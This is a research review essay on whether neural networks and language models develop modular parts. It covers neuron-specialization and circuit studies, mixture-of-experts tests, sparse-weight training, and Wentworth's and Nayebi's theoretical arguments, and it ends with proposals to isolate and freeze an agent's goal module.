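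Training coverage mattered as much as size. Ordinary networks also generalized poorly when a module was missing from training or when the training combinations fell into disconnected groups. Accuracy dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were unusually common. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis et al., 2025) similarly found that vision models generalized better when trained on a wider variety of concepts and combinations, but not when given more data alone. The added variety led the models to represent a combination as the sum of its parts, and the paper proves that this structure allows perfect generalization from few combinations. The pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were not perfect.

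### Cause or by-product

Redhardt and colleagues' networks generalized better when the task's parts could be computed from their hidden layers with a linear formula. This held across different network sizes and task descriptions. Similarly, four image generators drew unusual scenes more successfully when the parts of the prompt were easier to decode from their activity. These are correlations, so a decodable representation might help a network generalize, or both might result from better training. Giving a network a direct list of the parts was not enough to make it generalize, because the networks that failed lost this information in their deeper layers. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, note that researchers do not yet know when a representation with separate parts is sufficient for generalization.

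A linear formula can also read the parts from a network that has no modules. Each part might correspond to a direction in the activity of the whole layer, with every unit contributing to every direction, as in Saha and colleagues' tanh network. Redhardt and colleagues did not look for clusters of connections or remove groups of units. Their results refute the claim that modules must be built in, but do not show whether the networks formed modules during training. As evidence that ordinary networks can develop modular subnetworks, they cite *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), which used pruning to look for subroutines.

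There is little evidence that modules formed during training improve generalization. Qian and colleagues' weighted-activity penalty produced such modules, and the networks became more resistant to noise. But the researchers ran the tests on new quadrants with networks that had built-in modules and no such penalty. The learned modules also appeared only after training on many examples, and by then an ordinary network might generalize well too.

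To test whether modular wiring causes better generalization, one could take the wiring of a network that had become modular, reset its weights, and train it on only a few combinations of the same parts. The control would have the same number of connections in each layer, but in shuffled positions. If only the network with modular wiring did well on new combinations, the wiring would be responsible, not the connection penalty or the amount of earlier training. Testing on a new task with the same parts would show whether the modules are useful beyond the task that produced them.

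Even then, separate modules would help only with some kinds of new combination. In the worked example, separation is enough because each module has been trained on all ten values of its own input. Applying a known operation to an input on which the network has never used it requires reusing the module that learned the operation. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs, so training on one pair would not help with values missing from the other pair's training. The L1-trained networks in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* contained parts that worked in a new arrangement, but the researchers had to connect those parts themselves.

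## Modular structure in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Predicting well may require grammar, arithmetic or a guess about how a character feels, so ordinary training already resembles training on many tasks at once. Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens and MLP blocks (small fully connected networks) process each token separately. Every head and block reads from a shared set of signals, the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

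This design makes structural modularity hard to measure. In 2022, a project in a training programme for alignment researchers looked for modules in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* reports that there was no good way to turn attention into a graph, partly because it was unclear how large the graph should be. The project instead compared the models' activity on news articles, research papers and code, and found no strong evidence for or against modules. Larger studies have since focused on function, meaning which parts of a model matter for which tasks.

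### Different neurons for different kinds of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, a different brain network supports each domain, and the researchers asked whether language models divide the work in the same way. They assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each network, although many of the tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner.

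Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons responsible, the researchers used attribution patching, which gives each neuron in the MLP blocks the score

(h_original − h_alternative) · ∂m/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activity on each prompt and m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the difference affects the answer. If its activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the slope is 0.2, its score is 0.4. The score estimates how much the preference would change if the neuron had its activity from the other prompt.

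For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks shared about 23 per cent of their top neurons within a domain and about 6 per cent across domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps recovered the four domains fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

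Han and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the answers. While the model performed one task, they gave the top neurons for another task the activity those neurons would have had on the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain in Han and colleagues | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
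|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The overall pattern appeared in all six models. For social reasoning, however, the difference between the accuracy drops was not statistically significant. Some tasks within a domain are also near-duplicates, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, which raises the average overlap. But Han and colleagues report that even quite different tasks in a domain, such as arithmetic and code, shared more neurons than tasks from different domains did.

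### Could the prompts explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains from the prompts alone, using four measures of similarity. The best measure, based on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning), scored 0.39, half the score for neuron overlap. Sharing a domain still predicted overlap after they corrected for each kind of similarity, although the effect was much weaker when they corrected for sentence embeddings.

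They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs, but in less than 10 per cent of the pairs in each reasoning domain, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It usually chose the same answer for both prompts. Overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but the ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks, where the difference was only borderline significant. The datasets alone therefore don't produce a clear separation between the three kinds of reasoning.

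GPT-2 is a limited control because it differs from the other models in size and training as well as in ability. It also rarely answers correctly, so a method for identifying the neurons behind correct answers has little to find. Applying the method to one large model at several stages of training would be more informative.

Neither control rules out an effect of the answers themselves. Answers to arithmetic problems are numbers, while answers to emotion problems are words such as "joyful". Han and colleagues measured activity at the last token before the answer, where a neuron that promotes numbers could score highly regardless of how the model calculated the result. Comparing tasks from different domains that have the same answer words would show how much the answers affect the scores.

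### A few specialized neurons are not a module

The separation is clearest among the most influential neurons. When Han and colleagues used the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them, and the ratio of the two fell from 4.3 to 1.4. They note that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5 per cent would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent, so most of the similarity between domains must have another cause. They suggest that the larger sets include less specialized neurons that many tasks use.

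The accuracy drops also depend on how the researchers changed the neurons' activity. Inserting activity from the other prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and in a model with 32 billion parameters this reduced within-domain accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their average activity reduced it by only 8.0 points, and setting them to zero by 6.2. Drops were still larger within domains than between them, so the neurons are specialized, but the model can give most of its correct answers without them.

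Overlap also doesn't measure how strongly two groups of neurons interact. Two domains could use entirely different neurons that constantly exchange signals through the residual stream. Han and colleagues themselves suggest that language neurons in early layers prepare the input for the reasoning neurons in later ones. Their results are therefore evidence of functional specialization, but not of structural modularity.

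The results also do not show what caused the specialization, because Han and colleagues studied finished models and did not vary how they were trained. They do conclude that specialization does not require a need to save energy. Neural activity uses a lot of energy, and a brain can save some by using a separate group of neurons for each kind of task, but a language model's training loss does not penalize active neurons.

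That conclusion follows for the kind of specialization they measured. It doesn't rule out a role for energy costs in the brain, as they acknowledge, or imply that language models would develop the brain's much stronger physical separation. Training also often imposes some cost on connections, because developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks weights much as an L2 penalty does. The models learned from text written by people, so their similarity to human brains is not fully independent evidence that intelligent systems tend to be modular.

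Han and colleagues suggest that specialization instead keeps different computations from interfering with each other, both while the model processes text and while it learns. This is plausible but untested. Bullinaria's experiments give some reason to doubt it, because interference did little damage in networks trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text could test the idea.

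### Large parts overlap and small parts vary

The evidence for separate mechanisms depends heavily on the size of the parts that researchers examine. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They looked for circuits, small sets of parts that cause a particular behaviour. They defined a task's circuit as the parts whose attribution scores ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

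They then removed circuits and measured the specificity gap, which is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with single neurons from the MLP blocks.

| Result in Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
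| The same, with another attribution method | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, with another attribution method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as removing its own. In one model, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any neurons. Addition was a partial exception, because removing the parts found only in its circuit eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

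The neuron results agree with Han and colleagues' finding that different tasks depend on different neurons. But most of the neurons that mattered for one example did not matter consistently for other examples. In a model with 229,376 neurons, an example's circuit contains about 22,900, and at the median rate only about 900 of these belong to the task's circuit. Someone who understood those 900 neurons would know something specific about the task but would miss most of the neurons involved in any particular answer.

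The circuits found also depend on the attribution method. With whole heads and blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent on average, less than the 56 per cent overlap between the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks. A claim that a model has a separate circuit for some task therefore needs to hold under more than one method.

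Other studies from 2026 found extensive sharing between related tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade pieces of text. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two grading tasks shared about half or more of their components. The shared components may form a reusable mechanism for evaluation, as an engineer would want. They may also include general machinery required for every task, as Li and Subramani found. A comparison with an unrelated task would help to separate the two.

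Attention heads seem to be more specific than whole MLP blocks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads that represent which task the model is performing. On average, 73 per cent of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. A head could serve several tasks but produce different outputs for each, so tasks that share a head do not always use it for the same function.

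A compact circuit can contain two unrelated mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model solves in different ways, then searched for a single circuit. The circuit it found combined parts of both mechanisms. It reproduced the model's behaviour on both tasks about as well as a separate circuit for each task did, although neither of those separate circuits worked well on the other task. Finding one circuit for a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model handles it with one module.

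### Models with built-in compartments

Some language models already have separate parts that could become modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tests whether the experts in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model, specialize. Each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that is always active.

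The researchers recorded which experts the model favoured for six kinds of text and chose a family of 16 for each. Before removing any experts, they set two conditions for calling a family modular. Removing the family had to increase prediction loss on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did. The increase on any other kind in the same group (languages or capabilities) also had to be at most a third of the increase on its own kind. The table gives the increases in prediction loss.

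| Family in Salomone and colleagues | Own kind of text | Upper range for random experts | Worst effect on another kind | Passes the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No |

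Only the Arabic family passed the test once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Removing it reduced the typical probability of the correct next token in Arabic text to about a sixth of what it had been. Spanish and mathematics passed a looser version of the test, and code narrowly failed. Spanish had looked clearly separate on a different collection of texts.

The result for mathematics depended on how the researchers measured damage. When they asked the model to solve problems, removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 points on a general reasoning test. The samples were small (only 25 mathematics problems), but the result suggests that the two abilities share experts. Salomone and colleagues propose that Arabic separates more easily because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning use some of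 the same computations.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Han and colleagues. A family of 16 experts is an eighth of the 128, a much larger share than the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, and the test measures the worst side effect instead of the average. Specialized neurons could also be spread across experts that do other work. Still, as in Mittal and colleagues' smaller networks, the built-in compartments did not reliably take on separate functions.

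### Training with very few connections

Few experiments have put pressure on a language model to become modular. The clearest example of a limit on connections is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with nearly all the weights nonzero and gradually lowered the number, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited the number of active units, though much less severely.

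To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction loss. Removing a circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so no other part of the model could fully replace it.

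Part of the difference in size may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted the nonzero weights within each circuit, and in a dense model nearly every possible connection has a nonzero weight. The circuits that the researchers could explain completely are better evidence. One of them closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive signal for one type and a negative signal for the other. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model produces. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels that carry signals) and 9 connections.

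Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

However, a small circuit is not necessarily a module. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. The bracket circuit needs 4 connections, but its six channels have 283 connections to other parts of the network. Limiting connections made it much easier to trace how the model performed one task, but did not isolate the parts that performed it. Some nodes also took part in several tasks, especially in the more complex circuits.

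Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. At a fixed size, making a model sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. The researchers struggled to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

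They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translated between the two models' activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the other mark. This is preliminary evidence that the two models represent the feature in compatible ways, but it does not show that the dense model has an equally small circuit.

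A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights had an understandable role, far more than in dense models. It also noted that one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. Understandable weights therefore need not belong to separate modules.

### Training for separate clusters

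Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections but not where they went. Golechha and colleagues did nearly the opposite, penalizing connections between clusters directly. For a given division of a weight matrix into clusters, they calculated

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights),

and trained the network to minimize its usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the pressure. With k equal clusters and randomly placed weights, C would be about 1/k. In an image classifier trained without this pressure, the best division they found into two clusters had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

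In a simple case, Golechha and colleagues found that this pressure fully separated the structure of every component they clustered in a one-layer transformer, which still learned modular addition perfectly. They also fine-tuned larger language models, using Wikipedia text for GPT-2 and Pythia and chemistry questions for Gemma, and divided layers into four clusters. They tested each cluster by switching it off and, separately, by switching off all the others.

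The clusters in Gemma did not specialize in particular areas of chemistry, with or without training for modularity, and this training made the model perform worse. For about 80 per cent of the examples in GPT-2, no single cluster could make the correct prediction. For the rest, usually only one or two of the four clusters could do so in the model trained for modularity, whereas three or four often could in the ordinary model. The training made the clusters less interchangeable, but they did not divide the work in any recognizable way. In image classifiers, some clusters specialized in particular classes, such as trucks, but so did clusters in ordinary networks.

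The evidence for smaller circuits comes only from the image classifiers. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, circuits contained about 61 per cent more parameters without the pressure than with it. The penalized connections made up less than 0.5 per cent of all parameters, so removing them cannot explain the difference. The computation must have changed elsewhere in the network too. Golechha and colleagues did not run this test on language models because the search for circuits required too much computation.

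The clusters may have failed to specialize partly because the penalty applied to each weight matrix separately. A module that spans several layers needs its clusters to line up from one layer to the next, and signals can also travel between clusters through attention and the residual stream. The researchers also chose the clusters arbitrarily before training, and suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong scale.

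Developers can instead choose each part's function, which neither a limit on connections nor a penalty on links between clusters specifies. Han and colleagues cite the example of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who trained a mixture-of-experts model with its division of experts based on the brain's networks. The model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer.

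## The argument that a modular world will produce decomposable AI

The experiments so far test what one pressure does to one kind of network. A more ambitious argument holds that training will tend to produce AI systems with understandable parts because the world consists of parts. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, developed this argument from the evolution experiments. In *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), he concluded that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". The AI Safety Camp team he mentored in 2022 hoped to turn this idea into a theorem.

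Neither Wentworth nor the team set the argument out as a list, but it needs five claims that appear in their writing:

1. The world consists of parts that vary fairly independently.
2. Training exposes an AI system to that variation.
3. The variation favours networks whose parts match the world's parts.
4. The training method can find such networks.
5. People can recognize the parts, which may include a separate part for the system's goal.

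### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems: A Program For Understanding Agents* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed looking for results about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, neural network training or competition for profit. A selection theorem can state a property of the best solutions without describing the process, but one must then assume separately that selection reaches them.

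The coherence theorems of decision theory, for example, imply that an agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, unless another strategy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains that such theorems can mislead because they assume that preferences do not depend on history. An ideal financial market does not act like a single utility maximizer, although the theorems seem to imply that it does, since nobody can reliably extract money from it. The rate at which its traders will exchange Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders have grown rich over time.

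In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth (2021) knew of no general selection theorem for modularity. He added in the interview that researchers did not yet have the right language for one. He called graph-based measures "hacky" and wanted a measure of the information that flows between subsystems. A reader who reviewed the programme a couple of years after it launched had seen little further research on it.

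### Objects with few variables

Wentworth bases his argument that the world is modular on his natural abstraction hypothesis. A water bottle contains about 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Noise wipes out most of the detail, so only a little information about the bottle affects distant objects. Wentworth proved a version of this for worlds where things interact only with their neighbours. In such worlds, information stays relevant at a great distance only if it survives each step between neighbours almost perfectly. He also hypothesises that many kinds of learner will converge on the same short summaries, and that people mostly use them too. In 2022 his mathematics did not yet cover learners.

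The AI Safety Camp team equated these summaries with the boundaries between parts of the environment that can change separately, such as temperature and terrain. But objects with short summaries do not have to vary independently. The rotation speeds of two meshed gears always change together, so a network trained on gearboxes does not need to keep them separate. The summaries can also depend on the observer's position. In the interview, Wentworth considers a house that broadcasts a television programme in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another, and he accepts that the natural abstractions may differ between the two.

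However, the argument can still hold when there is some correlation between factors. In Dorrell and colleagues' models, units could specialize in correlated factors as long as the data included enough of the extreme combinations.

### Changing examples and changing goals

Natural selection and gradient descent both work from limited samples of the environment. Wentworth argues that chance differences between samples should therefore favour solutions that still work when the environment changes slightly. The team wondered whether the random choice of training examples might act as a form of MVG.

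One reader objected that a soil microbe that lives for a week may be born in summer or winter, but its genome does not have to change every season if it includes a season sensor. The team replied that this leads to much the same result, since the summer and winter patterns of gene activity share most of their parts and the sensor switches only the rest. But a genome that does not have to change with the seasons gains nothing from being easy to change, which was the reason to expect modules under MVG. A language model is in a similar position. The preceding text usually indicates whether to continue in French or in Python, and the same weights have to handle both.

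*Evolution of Modularity* also gives ribosomes as an example of what happens without variation. Ribosomes build proteins, a job that hardly varies, and most of their pieces have no obvious separate function. If the argument is right, whatever stays constant throughout an AI system's training should not separate into modules either. That could include a goal that never changes, which is one of the things safety researchers would most like to isolate.

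### What counts as a modular change

Wentworth cites both biology and simulations as evidence that variation produces matching parts. Different bacteria need to approach or avoid different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. Animals may face new food without having to breathe differently, and they have separate organs for digestion and breathing. Wentworth acknowledges that he has seen only qualitative evidence that varying goals caused this separation.

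Organs may also be a poor guide to neural networks. A reader of the team's posts argued that cells with the same job sit together because digestive cells have to be near the food and muscle cells have to line up to pull together. In a fully connected network, any unit can receive signals from every unit in the previous layer, with no penalty for distance. The team agreed that distance matters in bodies, but pointed out that networks on computers are sometimes modular even though distance doesn't matter there.

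The team tried to make the claim precise by defining a modular change. A change of goal is modular if each goal has a good network and the two networks differ only inside one module. The definition covers only networks with many more weights than the task requires, and the team expected to replace its yes-or-no answer with a scale later. Switching the retina task from AND to OR qualifies, because two good networks can differ in a single bias. The definition requires only that such a pair exists and, as the team said, leaves open whether selection would favour those networks.

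The team had accepted that spare weights make the definition too easy to satisfy, even for a switch between unrelated tasks. They hoped that measuring the information shared between a module and the output would show which weights were relevant.

Requiring the unchanged weights to be necessary for both goals is not quite enough, because a first layer that only passes on the input would meet that condition. A stricter definition could require the module that changes to be smaller than any network that performs the new task from scratch. This would exclude switches between tasks that share no useful computation but still include the retina switch. Any version also needs an independent definition of a module, and the team was using a normalized Q score that it considered unsatisfactory.

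### Connection costs as a rival explanation

Clune and colleagues produced modular networks under a fixed goal by adding a connection cost, so biological modularity might not come from changing goals. Wentworth doubted that connection costs were the main cause in biology. If they were, he argued, organisms should use a large share of their resources on connections, but bacterial signalling molecules take few resources to make because a cell needs few copies. He also thought that a cost would produce modules only if it roughly balanced the benefit of the connections, and that something as widespread in nature as modularity should have a cause that doesn't depend on such a balance. He made an exception for the human brain, where connection costs are plausibly a major factor.

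The point about resources has good replies. Clune and colleagues listed costs other than materials and energy, such as slower signals and the limited space for regulatory molecules to attach near a gene. One of the team's readers added that guiding a long nerve connection to its target is difficult during development. A cost also doesn't have to be large in total to affect the wiring. An L1 penalty, for example, removes a connection whenever its benefit is smaller than its cost.

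Wentworth's concern about balance fits the gradient-descent experiments better. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, later layers specialized much more at a penalty strength of 5 than at 1. Soligo and colleagues' agents lost more than a tenth of their success rate on two tasks at the penalty strength that separated their modules.

The team concluded that connection costs are a cause of modularity but not the only one. If they are the main cause, the modularity of AI systems will depend more on what developers choose to penalize than on the structure of the world.

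### Are modular solutions easier to find?

Wentworth expects the most useful selection theorems to concern broad optima, such as broad minima of the loss, because both evolution and gradient descent have trouble finding narrow ones. He offers a calculation to show that modular solutions are broad. Near the best solution, the loss for two weights is approximately a constant plus

½ · (a·x² + b·y² + 2c·x·y),

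where x and y are the weights' distances from their best values and c measures how strongly they interact. Wentworth measures breadth by the determinant, ab − c², and concludes that the optimum is broadest when the interaction is small.

The calculation supports the opposite conclusion. The area in which the loss rises by less than ε is 2πε/√(ab − c²), so a smaller determinant means a broader optimum. With a = b = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.9 makes the area about 2.3 times as large, because a change in one weight can compensate for a change in the other. The result depends on how breadth is measured. The average rise in loss from a small change in a random direction does not depend on c, while the curvature in the worst direction rises from 1 to 1.9.

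Wentworth has a better argument based on the signals between modules. In the retina task, the left detector receives only 16 possible half-pictures. Keeping its single output the same on all of them imposes at most 16 conditions, so a detector with 100 weights has at least 84 independent directions in which small weight changes have almost no effect on the output. Modular solutions can therefore be broad, but this doesn't establish that they are broader than non-modular solutions with as many spare weights.

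Charlie Steiner, commenting on Wentworth's post, questioned whether insensitivity to change is the right property. Evolution seems to have favoured body plans in which a small mutation can have a large effect, such as adding a whole body segment, that is not automatically harmful. If so, modules would help because they make useful changes easy, and a preference for broad optima would not explain them.

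Even if modular solutions have an advantage, a particular optimizer may not respond to it. The team failed to reproduce the retina result with evolution, and ordinary gradient descent does not select for networks that adapt quickly.

### A theorem about memory

In March 2026, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University published *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a paper with a result that seems to be the theorem Wentworth was looking for. In a June 2026 post of the same title, Nayebi credits Wentworth's observation about modular environments and states that an agent that does well on distinct tasks must have "internal informational modularity". The March paper contains the proof.

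In the paper, an agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up. If the event has probability p and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret is

w · 4m / (1 + 2m), where m = |p − ½|.

Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with m at least γ. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it bets the same way, so its two probabilities of betting wrongly add up to 1. Its average regret is then at least c/2, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). When γ = 0.3, this lower bound is 0.375. An agent with low regret therefore cannot often confuse such histories.

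The modularity result divides the bets into blocks that do not overlap and applies the same reasoning to each:

q_i ≤ 2δ / (s_i · c).

Here δ is the average regret and s_i is the share of bets in block i. The left side, q_i, is the probability that a random pair of histories leaves the agent in the same memory state and a random bet from block i has confident, opposite answers for the two. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.3, q_i is at most 5.3 per cent for a block with half the bets. For a block with 1 per cent of the bets, the bound is 267 per cent, so it doesn't restrict q_i.

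A commenter on the post asked whether Nayebi's results hold only in the limit. Nayebi replied that his bounds for recovering an agent's model of the world depend explicitly on the agent's regret and the number of goals. The modularity bound also holds at any level of regret, but it does not give the amount of training an agent needs to reach that level.

The result constrains what an agent remembers, but not how it organizes its memory. An agent that stores its entire history satisfies the bound perfectly, because no two histories leave it in the same state. Scrambling the memory with any reversible code leaves every q_i unchanged. For example, if one block of bets depends on a bit s and another on a bit t, the agent can store either s and t separately or s + t and s − t. Two blocks can also depend on the same fact in different ways, so that one shared bit is enough for both.

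The theorem therefore does not constrain the weights or require separate storage for separate tasks. It also gives no reason to expect a retina network with a fixed goal to form two detectors, because the network receives the whole picture at once and needs no memory.

Nayebi goes further in the paper's discussion, suggesting that modular specialization should emerge across architectures as AI systems become more capable, but his theorem does not establish this. The post does acknowledge that no theorem can prove an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

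### Would people recognize the parts?

Wentworth himself described how a system could perform perfectly without any recognizable structure, by encrypting its inputs, computing on what looks like noise, and decrypting the result. He therefore expects recognizable structure to come from some combination of broad optima and robustness to changes in the data, not from good performance alone.

Wentworth supports the idea of shared abstractions by pointing to how quickly children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a learner that considered every possible rule for which of them contain an apple would need about that many examples. Babies need one or two, so they must already favour certain ways of dividing up the world. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions explain which ones. The example shows that human learners share a bias of this kind, but it doesn't show that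 neural networks have the same one.

A network could also learn a human concept without having a module for it. Wentworth distinguishes abstraction, which is about the structure of the world, from modularity, which is about the structure of the system, and treats a match between them as a claim that needs its own support. For example, the concept "apple" might correspond to a pattern of activity across every unit in a layer, in which case researchers could detect the concept but not find a separate circuit for it.

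Nayebi also proves that if two agents learn the same tasks with regret approaching zero, and neither remembers more than it needs, the memory of each can be translated into the memory of the other. The translation can be any reversible code, so the theorem does not show that either memory is easy to read. In the comments, Nayebi described later work that gives conditions under which two networks would match unit by unit, apart from the order and scale of the units. Findings about one network would then help explain the other, but both could still be equally tangled.

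### Finding a goal by changing it

A separate module for an agent's goal would be especially important for safety, because researchers could then examine or change what the agent is trying to do. Wentworth thinks large evolved agents in complex environments probably have separate modules for goals, search and models of the world.

Part of his argument is that training can't always make all of an agent's choices in advance. Picking one strategy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings of the options. Training can do all ten if the best strategy is always the same, but the agent has to do some of them itself if the best strategy depends on something it learns only while acting. The agent then has a reason to search for good actions as it acts, but that search could use a goal that is spread throughout the network.

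The AI Safety Camp team suggested creating a goal module deliberately. They would train a reinforcement-learning agent in a small two-dimensional world where the objective kept changing but the navigation skills it needed stayed the same, perhaps adding a connection cost to further encourage modularity. The part of the network that changed with the objective would be the candidate goal module. The team also considered the reverse, keeping the goal fixed while varying the skills needed to reach it. They described the whole idea as vague and many months away, if feasible at all.

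The team then imagined using this method on a much more powerful system. Developers would first train a weak agent whose goals they could inspect and correct. They would locate the goal module, freeze its weights, and let the rest of the system grow far more capable, while shaping the training so that the system kept using the frozen module. The team highly doubted that this could work.

A reader asked why freezing would be necessary, since an agent that already had the right values might keep them during further training. The team replied that an agent weak enough to train safely would probably be too weak to work out how to preserve its values.

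Freezing the weights would not necessarily preserve the goal either. Suppose the frozen module gives a high score when signal A is high, and signal A measures progress towards a target. If later training makes signal A measure the battery level instead, the frozen weights will give a high score for a full battery. Developers would have to preserve the meaning of the module's inputs as well as its weights, while the rest of the system learned new ways to represent the world.

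The first stage of the proposal is easy to test in small agents. An experimenter could train two copies of an agent on different objectives, then move the suspected goal module from the first copy to the second. If the second copy then pursued the first's objective with its skills intact, the module would be a goal module. The modules that Soligo and colleagues found in their grid-world agents handled movement along different axes, but those experiments did not vary the objective to isolate a goal.

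### Modules that people can use

Even a clearly modular network may be hard to inspect, edit or predict part by part. A person can inspect a part only if it does something they can describe and check. Liu and colleagues' network for modular addition had three clearly separate modules, but none performed a recognizable subtask by itself.

Editing a network requires that changing one part has the intended effect everywhere it should and nowhere else. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice, with separate weights for each of two pairs of numbers. Correcting an error in one adder would leave the same error in the other. Clear separation between parts makes side effects less likely, but it doesn't ensure that each function exists in only one place.

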